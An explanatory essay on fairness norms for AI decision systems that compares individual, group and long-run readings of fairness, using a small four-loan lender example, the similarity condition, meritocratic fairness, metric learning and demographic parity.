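# Individual, group and long-run readings of fairness norms for AI decision systems

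## What "treat everyone fairly" leaves open

A fairness norm for an AI decision system is a requirement on how the system may treat the people it decides about. Banks use such systems to approve loans, employers use them to screen applicants, and US courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Research on these norms grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a risk-scoring program those courts widely used. ProPublica found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS disputed the finding and maintained that its tool was fair. Researchers had already debated how to measure fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, but that debate faded, largely because nobody could say clearly when to prefer one competing definition over another.

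A published norm can leave this difficulty unaddressed. Microsoft's public page on responsible AI, *Principles and approach*, states that "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Microsoft's training unit *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI* goes a little further, saying that systems should avoid treating "similarly situated groups of people" in different ways. Its example, though, concerns individuals: a system that advises on loan applications should make the same recommendation to everyone in similar financial circumstances. A lender can meet either the group requirement or the individual one while breaking the other. Neither document specifies a period over which to check for fairness.

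### Three choices the wording does not settle

Someone who has to turn "treat everyone fairly" into a program must first decide whom to compare with whom. Individual fairness requires a system to treat people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the decision. Group fairness requires some statistic of the decisions to be equal, or nearly equal, across protected groups. A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not wrongly depend.

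Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, trained decision systems on simulated hiring and fraud detection, and observed that group and individual notions of fairness do not necessarily imply one another. Group statistics distinguish people only by group membership, so a lender can hit the target while choosing arbitrarily within each group. Comparisons between individuals, in turn, do not total the results by group. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that both families of measures reflect the same moral and political concerns, and that apparent clashes come from unstated assumptions about what a particular decision is for. That may well be right in principle, but a program needs a formula, so whoever writes the norm still has to state those assumptions.

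"Treat everyone fairly" also leaves open when to judge fairness. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. Under one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses a month for two months, then country B receives the same for the next two. Under the other, each country receives 10,000 doses a month for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, so an auditor who looks only at the end sees no difference. An auditor who looks every month sees that the first plan favours A for a time, and early doses may prevent illness that late doses cannot.

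Frequent fairness checks can mislead when they cover few decisions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a hiring process that, after considering three candidates from each group, has hired one from group A and two from group B. The hiring rates are one third and two thirds, but six decisions are too few for that difference to mean much. If fairness is assessed only up to a fixed end date, however, a system can behave fairly until the last decision that counts and show bias from then on. The norm might therefore apply to each decision, to each period, at the end of a finite run, or in the limit as decisions continue without end.

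The wording also leaves open whether fairness concerns the decisions themselves or their later effects on people. A loan can pay for training that leads to a better job, or it can become a debt the borrower cannot repay. Using a lending simulator, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) ask in *Simulating Eutopia* whether the decision-maker should seek parity in its decisions or in the outcomes after deployment. Parity in decisions means that the lender approves equally creditworthy applicants at equal rates in both groups, while parity in outcomes means that the groups end up equally wealthy. A lender can achieve the former even as the groups' wealth drifts far apart.

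Two units, four moments and two objects of concern make sixteen combinations, before anyone has picked a statistic or a tolerance. Some are odd, but several are reasonable meanings of "fairly".

### A small lender with four loans

Suppose eight people apply each month to a lender that has money for four loans. Four applicants belong to group A and have credit scores of 700, 700, 700 and 600. The other four belong to group B and have scores of 700, 600, 600 and 600. These eight scores are the same every month.

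A score is a number that summarises how likely an applicant is to repay. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use a similar lending model and assume that, within each group, a higher score always means a higher probability of repayment. Their model also lets the same score imply different probabilities in different groups, which the example ignores. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would repay if given a loan. The example doesn't specify repayment probabilities, but group A has three people at 700 and group B has one, so A has the higher base rate. A group's acceptance rate is the share of its applicants who get a loan.

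A decision rule, or "policy" in the technical papers, settles who gets one. Consider four:

- The cutoff rule: the lender accepts everyone at 700. That means three people from A and one from B, which uses up the four loans exactly.
- The equal-rate rule: the lender accepts the top two applicants in each group and settles ties by lot.
- The alternating rule: the lender accepts all of A in odd months and all of B in even months.
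- The lottery rule: the lender draws four of the eight names at random.

To compare the main readings of the norm, let s(i) be the score of person i, and let p(i, t) be the chance that a rule gives that person a loan in month t. Let r_A(t) and r_B(t) be the two groups' acceptance rates in month t alone, and let R_A(t) and R_B(t) be their acceptance rates over all months up to and including t.

| Reading | In words | In notation |
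|---|---|---|
| Same score, same chance | For all pairs of people, at all times | For every t and all applicants i, j in month t: if s(i) = s(j), then p(i, t) = p(j, t) |
| Equal rates every month | For all groups, at all times, on average | For every t: r_A(t) = r_B(t) |
| Equal rates in the limit | For all groups, in the limit | R_A(t) − R_B(t) → 0 as t → ∞ |

"Same score, same chance" is a minimal version of individual fairness, since it covers only people with identical scores and doesn't limit how differently a lender may treat applicants who score 700 and 690. Equal acceptance rates across groups are called demographic parity, one of several group criteria. The four rules fare as follows.

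| | Cutoff | Equal-rate | Alternating | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score, same chance | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Equal rates every month | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Equal rates in the limit | fails | holds | holds | holds |

The cutoff rule does not use group membership. Everyone at 700 gets a loan and no one at 600 does. The acceptance rates are therefore 75% for A and 25% for B every month, so the gap never closes.

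The equal-rate rule accepts half of each group every month, so the rates also match over any longer period. But applicants with the same score have different chances. The one person in B with a 700 is certain to get a loan, while only two of the three people in A with a 700 get one, so each has a two-in-three chance.

The alternating rule looks very unfair in any single month. In odd months the lender refuses B's best applicant and accepts A's weakest, and in even months it does roughly the reverse. Yet the cumulative gap between the groups is zero after every even month, and after odd months it shrinks, from 1 after the first month to 1/3 after the third and 1/5 after the fifth. The rule therefore satisfies equality in the limit, which requires only that this gap tend to zero.

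The lottery gives all eight people a chance of one half, but only 36 of the 70 possible draws give each group two loans, so in almost half of all months one group gets more loans than the other. Over many months, both groups' rates approach 50%. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) makes the general point that a decision-maker can be fair in expectation and still produce an arbitrarily biased record in the short run.

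The lottery's verdicts also depend on whether each norm is about results or chances. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025), uses sequences of coin tosses to separate the two. One can average how the coins landed, average how biased the coins were, or look only at the bias of the current coin. In the table, the row on scores is about chances, and the two rows on group rates are about loans actually made. If the group rows were about chances too, the lottery would pass them every month, because each group can always expect half its members to succeed. If the row on scores were about results, the lottery would fail it, because people with equal scores get different answers.

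None of the four rules passes on all three readings, but a lottery would. A lender that drew two names at random from each group would give all eight people the same chance and equalise the rates every month. Few lenders would accept this, because it ignores the scores completely.

### The trouble with "long-term fairness"

A lender defending the alternating rule would probably call it "fair in the long term". That phrase is common in the research literature, where it has more than one meaning.

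Alamdari and colleagues define the long-term fairness of a finite run of decisions as its fairness at the end. They measure how well each party has done over the whole record, then combine the measures once into a single number. On this definition, the alternating rule passes after twelve months, when each group has had six good months. After eleven months, A has had six and B five, so the rule misses exact equality by one eleventh of the good months.

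In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, by contrast, "long-term" refers to the limit of an infinite sequence. The paper adds a short-term requirement that the fairness measure stay within a tolerated interval at every moment after a starting period. In its running example, two companies bid equally for advertising space. Each company's share of the placements may vary between 40% and 60% in the short term but must converge to 50%.

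Valdrighi and colleagues give the phrase another meaning. They describe long-term fairness research as the study of decisions that reshape the population they act on. In this sense, one cannot judge the alternating rule by its acceptance rates. One would have to know how the loans affected the borrowers and what scores the two groups had when they came to the lender a year later. Palit and colleagues use the phrase in a similar way, since their simulator tracks how approvals change people's wealth and willingness to apply again.

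Some papers involve two of these meanings. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) models selections that change a disadvantaged group's scores over several steps, and measures fairness by the gap between group averages. Its discussion leaves a stronger notion, fairness at every time step rather than only at the end, for future work. It also acknowledges that fairness by this measure does not ensure fairness to individuals.

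This ambiguity is common across the field. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls long-term fairness an "umbrella term". It notes that researchers often use "temporal", "sequential", "non-static" or "dynamic" fairness instead, although these words refer to different aspects of the subject. The earliest work concerned pipelines, such as a hiring process that first shortlists candidates and then chooses among them, where time matters little beyond the order of the stages. The survey distinguishes four settings: systems that interact with a changing environment, populations that differ from the training data for any reason, decisions whose effects appear only after a delay, and predictions that alter what they predict. A result from one setting may not hold in another.

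Separate names are safer. Each of them applies to a decision sequence, meaning the ordered record of people, decisions and, where known, outcomes that a system produces. (The technical papers call this a trace.)

- End-of-sequence fairness is fairness judged once, when a finite sequence is complete. This is the sense in *Remembering to Be Fair*.
- Running fairness requires that a measure computed on all decisions so far stay within a tolerance at every moment after a starting period, the burn-in, during which there are too few decisions for stable rates. It differs from equal rates every month, which looks at each month alone. With a tolerance of ten percentage points and a burn-in that covers the first nine months, the alternating rule satisfies running fairness, though its monthly rates are never equal.
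- Limit fairness requires that the measure converge to an acceptable value as the number of decisions grows without bound. Equal rates in the limit is one instance.
- Delayed impact is the later change in people's circumstances that a decision rule causes, such as a rise or fall in credit scores. It describes an effect, and a norm about it still has to state which effects are acceptable and for whom.

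## Deciding like cases alike

The idea that a decision-maker should treat like cases alike is much older than computers. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects it with Aristotle's "justice as consistency". To go beyond the "same score, same chance" test, a norm needs a limit on how much a small difference between people may matter.

### The similarity condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a condition of this kind. For every pair of people x and y,

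D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M is the decision rule, which gives each person a probability for each possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of refusal. D measures how differently the rule treats two people, and the similarity metric d measures how far apart they are for the purpose of the decision. The difference in treatment may not exceed the distance. Later papers often write the condition as |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y), where f(x) is the chance of acceptance and the constant L sets how much difference in treatment each unit of distance permits. Dwork and colleagues don't need this constant because they build the scale into d. Mathematicians call a rule that meets such a condition Lipschitz.

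The metric is specific to one task, since two people can be alike as borrowers and quite unlike as nurses. The only formal requirements are that distances can't be negative, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and everyone is at distance zero from themselves. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, and they expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. The lender sets its own aims through a loss function, which assigns a loss to each outcome for each applicant. A computer can then efficiently find a rule with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. At least one rule always meets it, because giving everyone the same chance of each outcome does so under any metric.

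D can also be defined in more than one way. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest measure is the gap between two people's chances of acceptance. Dwork and colleagues also consider a measure based on ratios, under which a 1% chance and a 2% chance are far apart although the gap is only one percentage point. The examples below use the gap.

Suppose that a difference of 100 points in credit score counts as a distance of 1. Applicants at 690 and 700 are then 0.1 apart, so their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. Under the lender's cutoff of 700, an applicant at 700 is certain to get a loan and an applicant at 699 is certain to be refused. They are only 0.01 apart, so the condition allows their chances to differ by at most one percentage point, but they differ by 100. Moving the cutoff to 650 would create the same problem for applicants at 649 and 650.

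Every other yes-or-no rule also fails the condition, unless it gives everyone the same answer. Suppose there are applicants at every whole-number score from 600 to 700. The chances of two neighbours may differ by at most 0.01, and a yes-or-no rule allows only chances of 0 and 1, so neighbours must get the same answer. The applicant at 601 is treated like the one at 600, the applicant at 602 like the one at 601, and so on up to 700. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) state more generally, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, that where people's features fill a connected range (one without gaps), only constant yes-or-no rules satisfy the condition. A larger L doesn't help on such a range, because the same argument works with smaller steps between neighbours.

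This is why the condition concerns chances. A lender could raise the chance of a loan by one percentage point for each point of score, from 0% at 600 to 100% at 700. An applicant at 650 would then have a 50% chance of getting a loan.

None of the eight applicants in the running example scores between 600 and 700. The two scores are exactly 1 apart, so the cutoff rule passes. Under a stricter metric that puts them 0.5 apart, it fails. If the lender then wants as many of its four loans as possible to go to people at 700, the best it can do is give each of them a 75% chance and everyone at 600 a 25% chance. As the distance shrinks towards zero, the best permitted rule approaches the lottery.

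A developer who dislikes random decisions might apply the condition to the system's scores and leave the cutoff alone. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) gives a reason to distrust that solution. Shah took a model trained on the COMPAS data and shrank each score's distance from one half to a tenth of its original size. The measured rate of violations fell from 22% to zero, but every yes-or-no decision at a cutoff of one half stayed the same, as did the model's 68% accuracy. The scores became less informative as probabilities, but a lender that looks only at the final decisions would not notice.

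### Never preferring the less qualified

The similarity condition limits the size of a difference in treatment but not its direction. A lender that gave its four loans to the four people who scored 600 and refused everyone who scored 700 would satisfy the condition whenever the cutoff rule does. Dwork and colleagues intended this neutrality, since one advertiser may want to reach people with good credit and another people with poor credit. But most applicants would expect a norm for lending to also forbid favoring people with lower scores over people with higher ones.

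Meritocratic fairness requires that a rule never prefer a less qualified person to a more qualified one. Ben-David and colleagues trace this norm to 2016 work by Joseph and co-authors. It requires ranking people by merit instead of measuring the distances between them. For loans, the natural ranking is by each applicant's true probability of repayment, which the lender can only estimate. The norm doesn't limit how large a difference in treatment may be, so it allows a cutoff between scores of 699 and 700.

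The lottery rule passes the similarity condition under every metric, because all eight applicants have the same chance. It also passes the meritocratic norm as worded, since nobody at 600 has a better chance than anybody at 700. But the formula Ben-David and colleagues print is stricter than their wording. It also counts equal treatment of unequally qualified people as a breach, so the lottery fails it. If the norm concerns results instead of chances, only one of the 70 possible draws satisfies it, the one that picks all four people at 700. Every other draw gives a loan to someone at 600 while refusing someone at 700.

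The table takes the credit score as the order of merit and lets equal chances pass.

| | Cutoff | Equal-rate | Alternating | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity condition, with 100 points as a distance of 1 | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| No less qualified person has a better chance | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| No less qualified person gets a loan that a more qualified one is refused | holds | fails | fails | fails in 69 of 70 draws |

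Under the equal-rate rule, each group B applicant at 600 has a one-in-three chance of a loan, and each group A applicant at 700 has a two-in-three chance. The chances therefore follow the order of merit, but the results never do, because every month one group A applicant at 700 goes without a loan while one group B applicant at 600 gets one.

### What a refused applicant can prove

Ben-David and colleagues ask what makes any fairness norm individual. They begin with an applicant who is rejected by one university and later graduates with distinction from a similar one. Her success shows that the first university misjudged her, but the misjudgement was not necessarily unfair. Her complaint becomes much stronger if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades.

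They hold that fairness always involves comparison, whether a norm protects individuals or groups, and they make this a formal requirement. If a population contains only one kind of applicant, nobody can be compared with anybody else, so a fairness notion must return the verdict "fair". Two rules that make the same decisions about everyone in the population must also receive the same verdict.

They argue that the k-finite evidence property distinguishes individual notions. A notion has this property if, for some fixed number k, the treatment of at most k people, called an evidence set, is enough to prove any unfair rule unfair. Every other rule that treats those people the same way must also count as unfair, regardless of how it treats others or who else applies.

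For the similarity condition, k is 2. Under the equal-rate rule, B's applicant at 700 and any of A's applicants at 700 are at distance zero, yet their chances differ by a third. A thousand further applicants would change neither the distance nor the chances, so these two people are enough to prove the breach. Two people are also enough to prove a breach of meritocratic fairness, if the less qualified one is preferred.

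Such evidence is hard to use in a dispute, because the pair proves a breach only if each applicant's chance of getting a loan is known, and a refused applicant usually sees only results. Under the lottery, someone refused at 700 can often point to another person at 700 who got a loan, but this doesn't prove a breach. The two results alone prove a breach only if the rule doesn't randomise, and the similarity condition excludes most rules of that kind anyway.

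No finite set of decisions can prove a breach of a norm that compares group rates, because decisions about further applicants can make the rates equal. Under the cutoff rule, three of A's four members got loans and only one of B's four did, which a critic might present as a breach of demographic parity. But suppose eight more members of B apply and all get loans. B's rate is then nine out of twelve, the same 75% as A's, even though the original eight decisions haven't changed. An auditor can still show that the rates were unequal in a particular month, but needs the whole month's record to do it.

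An evidence set can also contain more than two people. Ben-David and colleagues suggest a new norm, the convexity requirement, for cases where more of each feature always makes an applicant stronger. If a lender accepts one person with an income of 30 and savings of 10, and another with an income of 10 and savings of 30, it must also accept someone halfway between them, with 20 of each. With d features, proving a breach takes at most d + 2 people.

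They also require a meaningful individual notion of fairness to identify who was mistreated in each evidence set. The similarity condition identifies only a pair of people whose treatment differs too much, whereas a plaintiff has to show harm to a particular person. For loans, this is easy to fix by specifying that a loan is better than a refusal.

This direction also matters for finding patterns across groups. Suppose the only evidence against a rule is one pair, with one member from each group, and both members are equally common in their respective groups. Without a direction, the pair counts equally against the rule's treatment of each group, so no score built from it can show which group the rule harms.

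Ben-David and colleagues classify the common notions of fairness by these tests and by whether a verdict depends on what people later did, such as repaying a loan.

| Notion | Finite evidence? | Independent of actual outcomes? | Has a direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity condition | yes | yes | no |
| Fairness graph (pairs whom a person has judged similar) | yes | yes | no |
| Meritocratic fairness | yes | no | yes |
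| Convexity requirement | yes | yes | yes |
| Demographic parity | no | yes | no |
| Equalised odds | no | no | no |
| Equal opportunity | no | no | yes |

Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates across groups among those who would succeed, and equalised odds also requires them among those who would fail. A "yes" in the last column means something weaker for group notions than for individual ones, because for group notions Ben-David and colleagues ask only whether swapping the positive and negative labels could change the verdict. Equal opportunity gets a "yes" because the swap could change its verdict, although it can't identify a mistreated applicant.

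### Comparing rules that all fall short

Real systems seldom satisfy any of these notions perfectly, so a lender may have to choose between rules that are all somewhat unfair. One measure Ben-David and colleagues propose is the share of people who appear as the mistreated party in at least one evidence set. Another is the edit distance, the smallest share of decisions that would have to change to make the rule fair.

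The two measures can disagree sharply. If a lender accepts one of 100 applicants who are all similar to one another, its rule does terribly on the first measure, because 99% of the applicants can point to someone who did better for no good reason. It does almost perfectly on the edit distance, because changing 1% of the decisions repairs it. A lender worried only about lawsuits might well make that change, even though it takes the loan away from the one person who has it and helps nobody.

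Ben-David and colleagues also offer a way to compare rules without a single score. One rule is at least as fair as another if every evidence set against the first is also an evidence set against the second. The second rule then mistreats everyone the first does. They acknowledge that many pairs of rules can't be ranked this way, because each has evidence against it that the other lacks.

Counting evidence sets, or the people in them, also does not measure how large each breach is. For example, the lender's equal-rate rule and alternating rule both breach the norm "same score, same chance" in an even month, when the alternating rule gives loans to everyone in B and no one in A. The evidence against both rules is the same six pairs, each made up of one person from A and one from B with equal scores, and both rules mistreat the same four people, everyone in A. But the gap in chances within each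 pair is one third under the equal-rate rule and 1 under the alternating rule.

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), Kim, Reingold and Rothblum add a small allowance to the right-hand side of the similarity condition, so that minor breaches don't count. They also point out that no method that works from a sample can guarantee the condition for every pair of individuals in a population.

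Ben-David and colleagues calculate the share of mistreated people separately for each group. In the same example, the equal-rate rule mistreats everyone in A and no one in B, which a comparison of acceptance rates would not show because the two rates are equal. Unlike that comparison, their measure also identifies the mistreated individuals.

### Where the metric comes from

These verdicts all depend on the metric. Suppose the lender adds 50 points to every score in group B and treats a gap of 150 points as a distance of 1. Group A's applicants then have scores of 600 and 700, and group B's have 650 and 750. Under the equal-rate rule, people at 600, 650, 700 and 750 have chances of 0, one third, two thirds and 1. Each 50-point step raises the chance by one third, the most the condition allows, so the rule now meets the condition it failed before.

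Dwork and colleagues note that some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. One argument for this adjustment is that the original scores don't reflect potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources. People disagree about that argument, and the similarity condition can't settle the disagreement because applying it requires a metric that already reflects an answer.

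The choice of which pairs to compare matters just as much. Shah points out that if a norm compares people only within their own community, a system can satisfy it while giving everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1. The alternating rule would pass this test every month.

The main objection to the similarity condition is that it leaves the whole moral question to the choice of metric. Ben-David and colleagues write that the condition in a way "outsources" the problem of defining fair decisions. They also cite Räz, who found in 2024 that metric-based fairness can be gerrymandered. Dwork and colleagues called the availability of a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Christina Ilvento, in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), called the need to construct a metric for each task the most significant barrier to using the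 condition in practice.

The most developed reply is to learn the metric from human judgments. Ilvento imagines a "human fairness arbiter", a qualified and fair-minded person who answers a limited number of questions about who is similar to whom. An algorithm uses these answers to measure distances from a few representative individuals and extends the result to people the arbiter has never seen. The arbiter mostly makes relative judgments, which are easier than putting a number on a distance, but the method requires error-free answers.

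Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*. Their experts answer only questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", and may make mistakes. They assume that answers become more random as the two distances get closer to equal. From the answers, the algorithm estimates how much weight to give each feature and combination of features. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated metric, using two synthetic datasets and real data on employment, credit card default and diabetes. In each case, fairness under the estimated metric differed from fairness under the true one by less than 1%.

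Olson and colleagues, however, generated a "true" metric at random and simulated the answers to these questions instead of asking people. The experiments therefore test whether the algorithm can recover a metric when one exists and people's errors follow the assumed pattern. The method also needs many answers. Each synthetic dataset had 120 people, and the experiments used half of all possible triplets, which means roughly 840,000 simulated replies.

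*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) collected human judgments about predictions of reoffending and tested several metric-learning algorithms on them. In more recent work with the same data, Shah asked ten annotators to judge whether pairs of defendants were similar. There were 500 pairs from each of two racial groups, and the profiles omitted race. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

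Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 White respondents how large a gap in risk scores they would accept between similar defendants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median tolerance was about 0.04 among Black respondents and 0.06 among White respondents, a difference that may be due to chance. Tolerance varied much more within each group, and a single learned metric would hide that variation. By one estimate, the middle half of the Black respondents ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, and the middle half of the White respondents from 0.035 to 0.178.

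When Shah trained a model to tolerances of 0.04 and 0.06 instead of 0.10, violations of the stricter standard fell from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%. A developer may have to change scores much more if the standard is left unsettled. Shah considers five people with scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and two candidate standards. One protects the first and second person as a pair and the third and fourth as another. The other protects the second and third, and the fourth and fifth. Each standard allows a gap of 0.05 within a protected pair. A developer can satisfy either standard alone without moving any score by more than 0.1. To satisfy both, the developer must fit all five scores into a range of 0.2, which moves the highest and lowest by 0.4 each.

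Other researchers try to do without a metric. In 2019, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum proposed a fairness graph, which records only which pairs of people a human judge considers similar enough to deserve similar treatment, so nobody has to quantify the similarity. Other methods show a judge the decisions themselves and ask which are unfair. Mukherjee and co-authors observe in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) that these methods still depend on an oracle that can detect violations, and that one can view them as combining metric learning with enforcement. Both approaches give judges easier questions, but someone must still decide whose judgments to use.

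With a partial order, a judge decides which of two applicants should do at least as well as the other, or declines to rank them. An applicant with a higher income and smaller debts ranks above one who is worse on both counts, but if one has the higher income and the other the smaller debts, they can remain unranked. Ben-David and colleagues report that several critics of metrics consider partial orders a more natural way to compare people for many tasks. A partial order specifies who should do at least as well, which the similarity condition does not, but it gives up that condition's main protection. Two nearly identical applicants may receive very different treatment as long as the slightly better one gets the better outcome.

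Methods for enforcing a metric have advanced faster than methods for choosing one. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2025 that gives provable individual-fairness guarantees for deep neural networks. But *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a 2025 survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues, still describes defining a suitable metric as "non-trivial and context-dependent". According to Ben-David and colleagues, practitioners often take whichever metric is easily available without arguing that it suits the task. Many use the model's own output layer to measure who is similar, so the test checks the model's decisions against a measure of applicants' similarity that comes from the same model.

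## Equal rates across groups and the conflict with individual fairness

Group fairness needs no similarity metric. An auditor needs only the decisions, each person's group and, for some criteria, what happened afterwards.

### What equal rates promise

Demographic parity requires that

P(loan | A) = P(loan | B).

The left side is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant from group A gets a loan. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who would repay:

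P(loan | would repay, A) = P(loan | would repay, B).

Both formulas are about averages. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve members of B as often as members of A, but it doesn't require the lender to consider any individual's score. Dwork and colleagues warn of a firm that does business with the "wrong" members of a protected group, possibly to prove a point. The small lender could do this by accepting two of A's applicants at 700 and two of B's at 600, while refusing B's only applicant at 700. Both acceptance rates would be 50%, and if B's borrowers then defaulted, the lender would have a record to cite against the group.

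Equal opportunity rules out this trick if scores predict repayment well, because the lender would be refusing the one person in B most likely to repay. But it provides no guarantee for people who would not repay. It also doesn't specify which future repayers should get the loans, so a lender that accepts half of them in each group may choose that half however it likes.

Equal opportunity, unlike demographic parity, depends on which applicants would repay. Suppose everyone at 700 would repay and nobody at 600 would. The cutoff rule then satisfies equal opportunity because it accepts every future repayer in both groups. The equal-rate rule violates it because it accepts two of the three future repayers in A and the only one in B.

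Suppose instead that applicants at 700 have a 90% chance of repaying and applicants at 600 have a 50% chance. On average, A has 3.2 future repayers, 2.7 of them at 700, and B has 2.4, only 0.9 of them at 700. The cutoff rule accepts 84% of A's future repayers but only 38% of B's, because most of B's are at 600. The equal-rate rule accepts 56% of A's and 58% of B's. The cutoff rule now fails badly and the equal-rate rule nearly passes, although the scores and decisions haven't changed.

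The records of who succeeded can be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, note that the documentation for COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. An equal opportunity test on such data compares people who were not arrested rather than people who did not reoffend.

Past decisions are an even worse record. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a screening system at St George's Hospital Medical School, built from records of earlier manual screening. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, and the system came to associate race, birthplace and address with a lower likelihood of acceptance. That association persisted even after non-native speakers' English had improved. A developer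 who tested equal opportunity against those records would have treated the old rejections as correct.

Several group criteria cannot all be met at once when base rates differ. Predictive parity requires accepted applicants to repay at the same rate in both groups. In the COMPAS dispute, as Jacobs and Wallach recount, ProPublica compared error rates, while the company, Northpointe, replied that its high-risk label met predictive parity. Suppose 75% of group A and 25% of group B would repay, and a lender accepts 80% of future repayers and 20% of everyone else in each group. Out of 100 applicants from A, it accepts 60 who repay and 5 who don't. Out of 100 from B, it accepts 20 who repay and 15 who don't. The error rates are equal, but 92% of A's borrowers repay and only 57% of B's. The acceptance rates also differ, at 65% and 35%. Perfect prediction would achieve predictive parity, but the acceptance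 rates would still differ.

### Groups within groups

Suppose each group in the lending example consists of two women and two men, and the lender accepts only the women in A and the men in B. Half of each group gets a loan, as do half of the women and half of the men. Demographic parity therefore holds exactly when tested by group or by sex, yet no man in A and no woman in B gets a loan.

Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. The obvious remedy is to require equal rates for combinations of attributes as well, but *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* notes that the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, or 59,049 subgroups if a subgroup may leave some attributes open. Most of these will contain few applicants in any real dataset. A developer who forces the subgroups' rates to match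 may therefore overfit the rule to chance patterns that won't recur among later applicants.

As subgroups shrink, the norm becomes more like an individual one. At the extreme, each person is a subgroup, and two people are enough to prove a breach. Demographic parity then gives everyone the same chance of a loan whatever their scores, which is the lottery rule, while equal opportunity gives the same chance to everyone who would repay. To yield the similarity condition, "same score, same chance", the norm must compare subgroups only among applicants with equal scores.

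### What the small lender has to give up

The equal-rate rule reaches 50% in each group by giving everyone in A a chance 33 percentage points lower than that of a person in B with the same score.

The lender can't avoid this while still favouring higher scores. Suppose its rule uses only the score and accepts applicants with probability h at 700 and l at 600. The acceptance rates are then (3h + l)/4 in A and (h + 3l)/4 in B, so the gap between them is (h − l)/2, which is zero only when h equals l. To equalise the rates, the lender must either take group membership into account or ignore the score.

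*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) presents a general version of this argument. If a model's predictions differ between groups and a developer adjusts them as little as possible to achieve demographic parity, the adjustment must depend on group membership. Two people with the same features and the same original prediction can then receive different results. If the developer did not have to keep changes to a minimum, they could achieve parity without using group membership by giving everyone the same prediction.

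The table compares five ways of distributing the four loans. Gaps are in percentage points, and the last column is an average over many months.

| Rule | A at 700 | A at 600 | B at 700 | B at 600 | Gap between group rates | Gap between equal scores | Loans to people at 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Softened cutoff | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 25 | 0 | 3 |
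| Equal-rate | 67% | 0% | 100% | 33% | 0 | 33 | 3 |
| Compromise | 55% | 35% | 65% | 45% | 0 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Two names at random from each group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The softened cutoff and the equal-rate rule each give three of the four loans to people at 700. The softened cutoff treats equal scores equally but leaves a gap of 25 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. The equal-rate rule closes that gap, but people with the same score in different groups then differ by 33 percentage points in their chance of a loan. The lender could close both gaps by drawing names at random within each group, but then only two loans would go to people at 700.

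### How far apart the groups are

Dwork and colleagues also asked when a rule that satisfies the similarity condition will produce equal rates as a by-product. They found that this depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is pictured as a pile of earth spread over the possible scores, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels. Under any rule that meets the condition, the acceptance rates of two groups can differ by at most this distance.

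One can find the distance between two groups of four by pairing each member of A with a member of B as closely as possible and averaging the distances within the pairs. One of A's applicants at 700 goes with B's applicant at 700, and A's applicant at 600 goes with one of B's at 600, so both pairs are at distance zero. The other two pairs each join a 700 with a 600. If d is the distance between those scores, the average is (0 + 0 + d + d)/4, or d/2. Paired applicants' chances of acceptance can differ by no more than the distance between them, so the groups' acceptance rates, which are the averages of those chances, can differ by no more than d/2.

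If the metric's distance between scores of 600 and 700 is 0.2, the two groups' approval rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A lender reaches this limit by giving applicants a 60% chance of approval at 700 and a 40% chance at 600, which results in group rates of 55% and 45%. If the distance is 1, the limit is 50 points, which equals the gap under the cutoff rule. Whoever sets the metric therefore also sets the largest gap between groups that an individually fair lender may produce.

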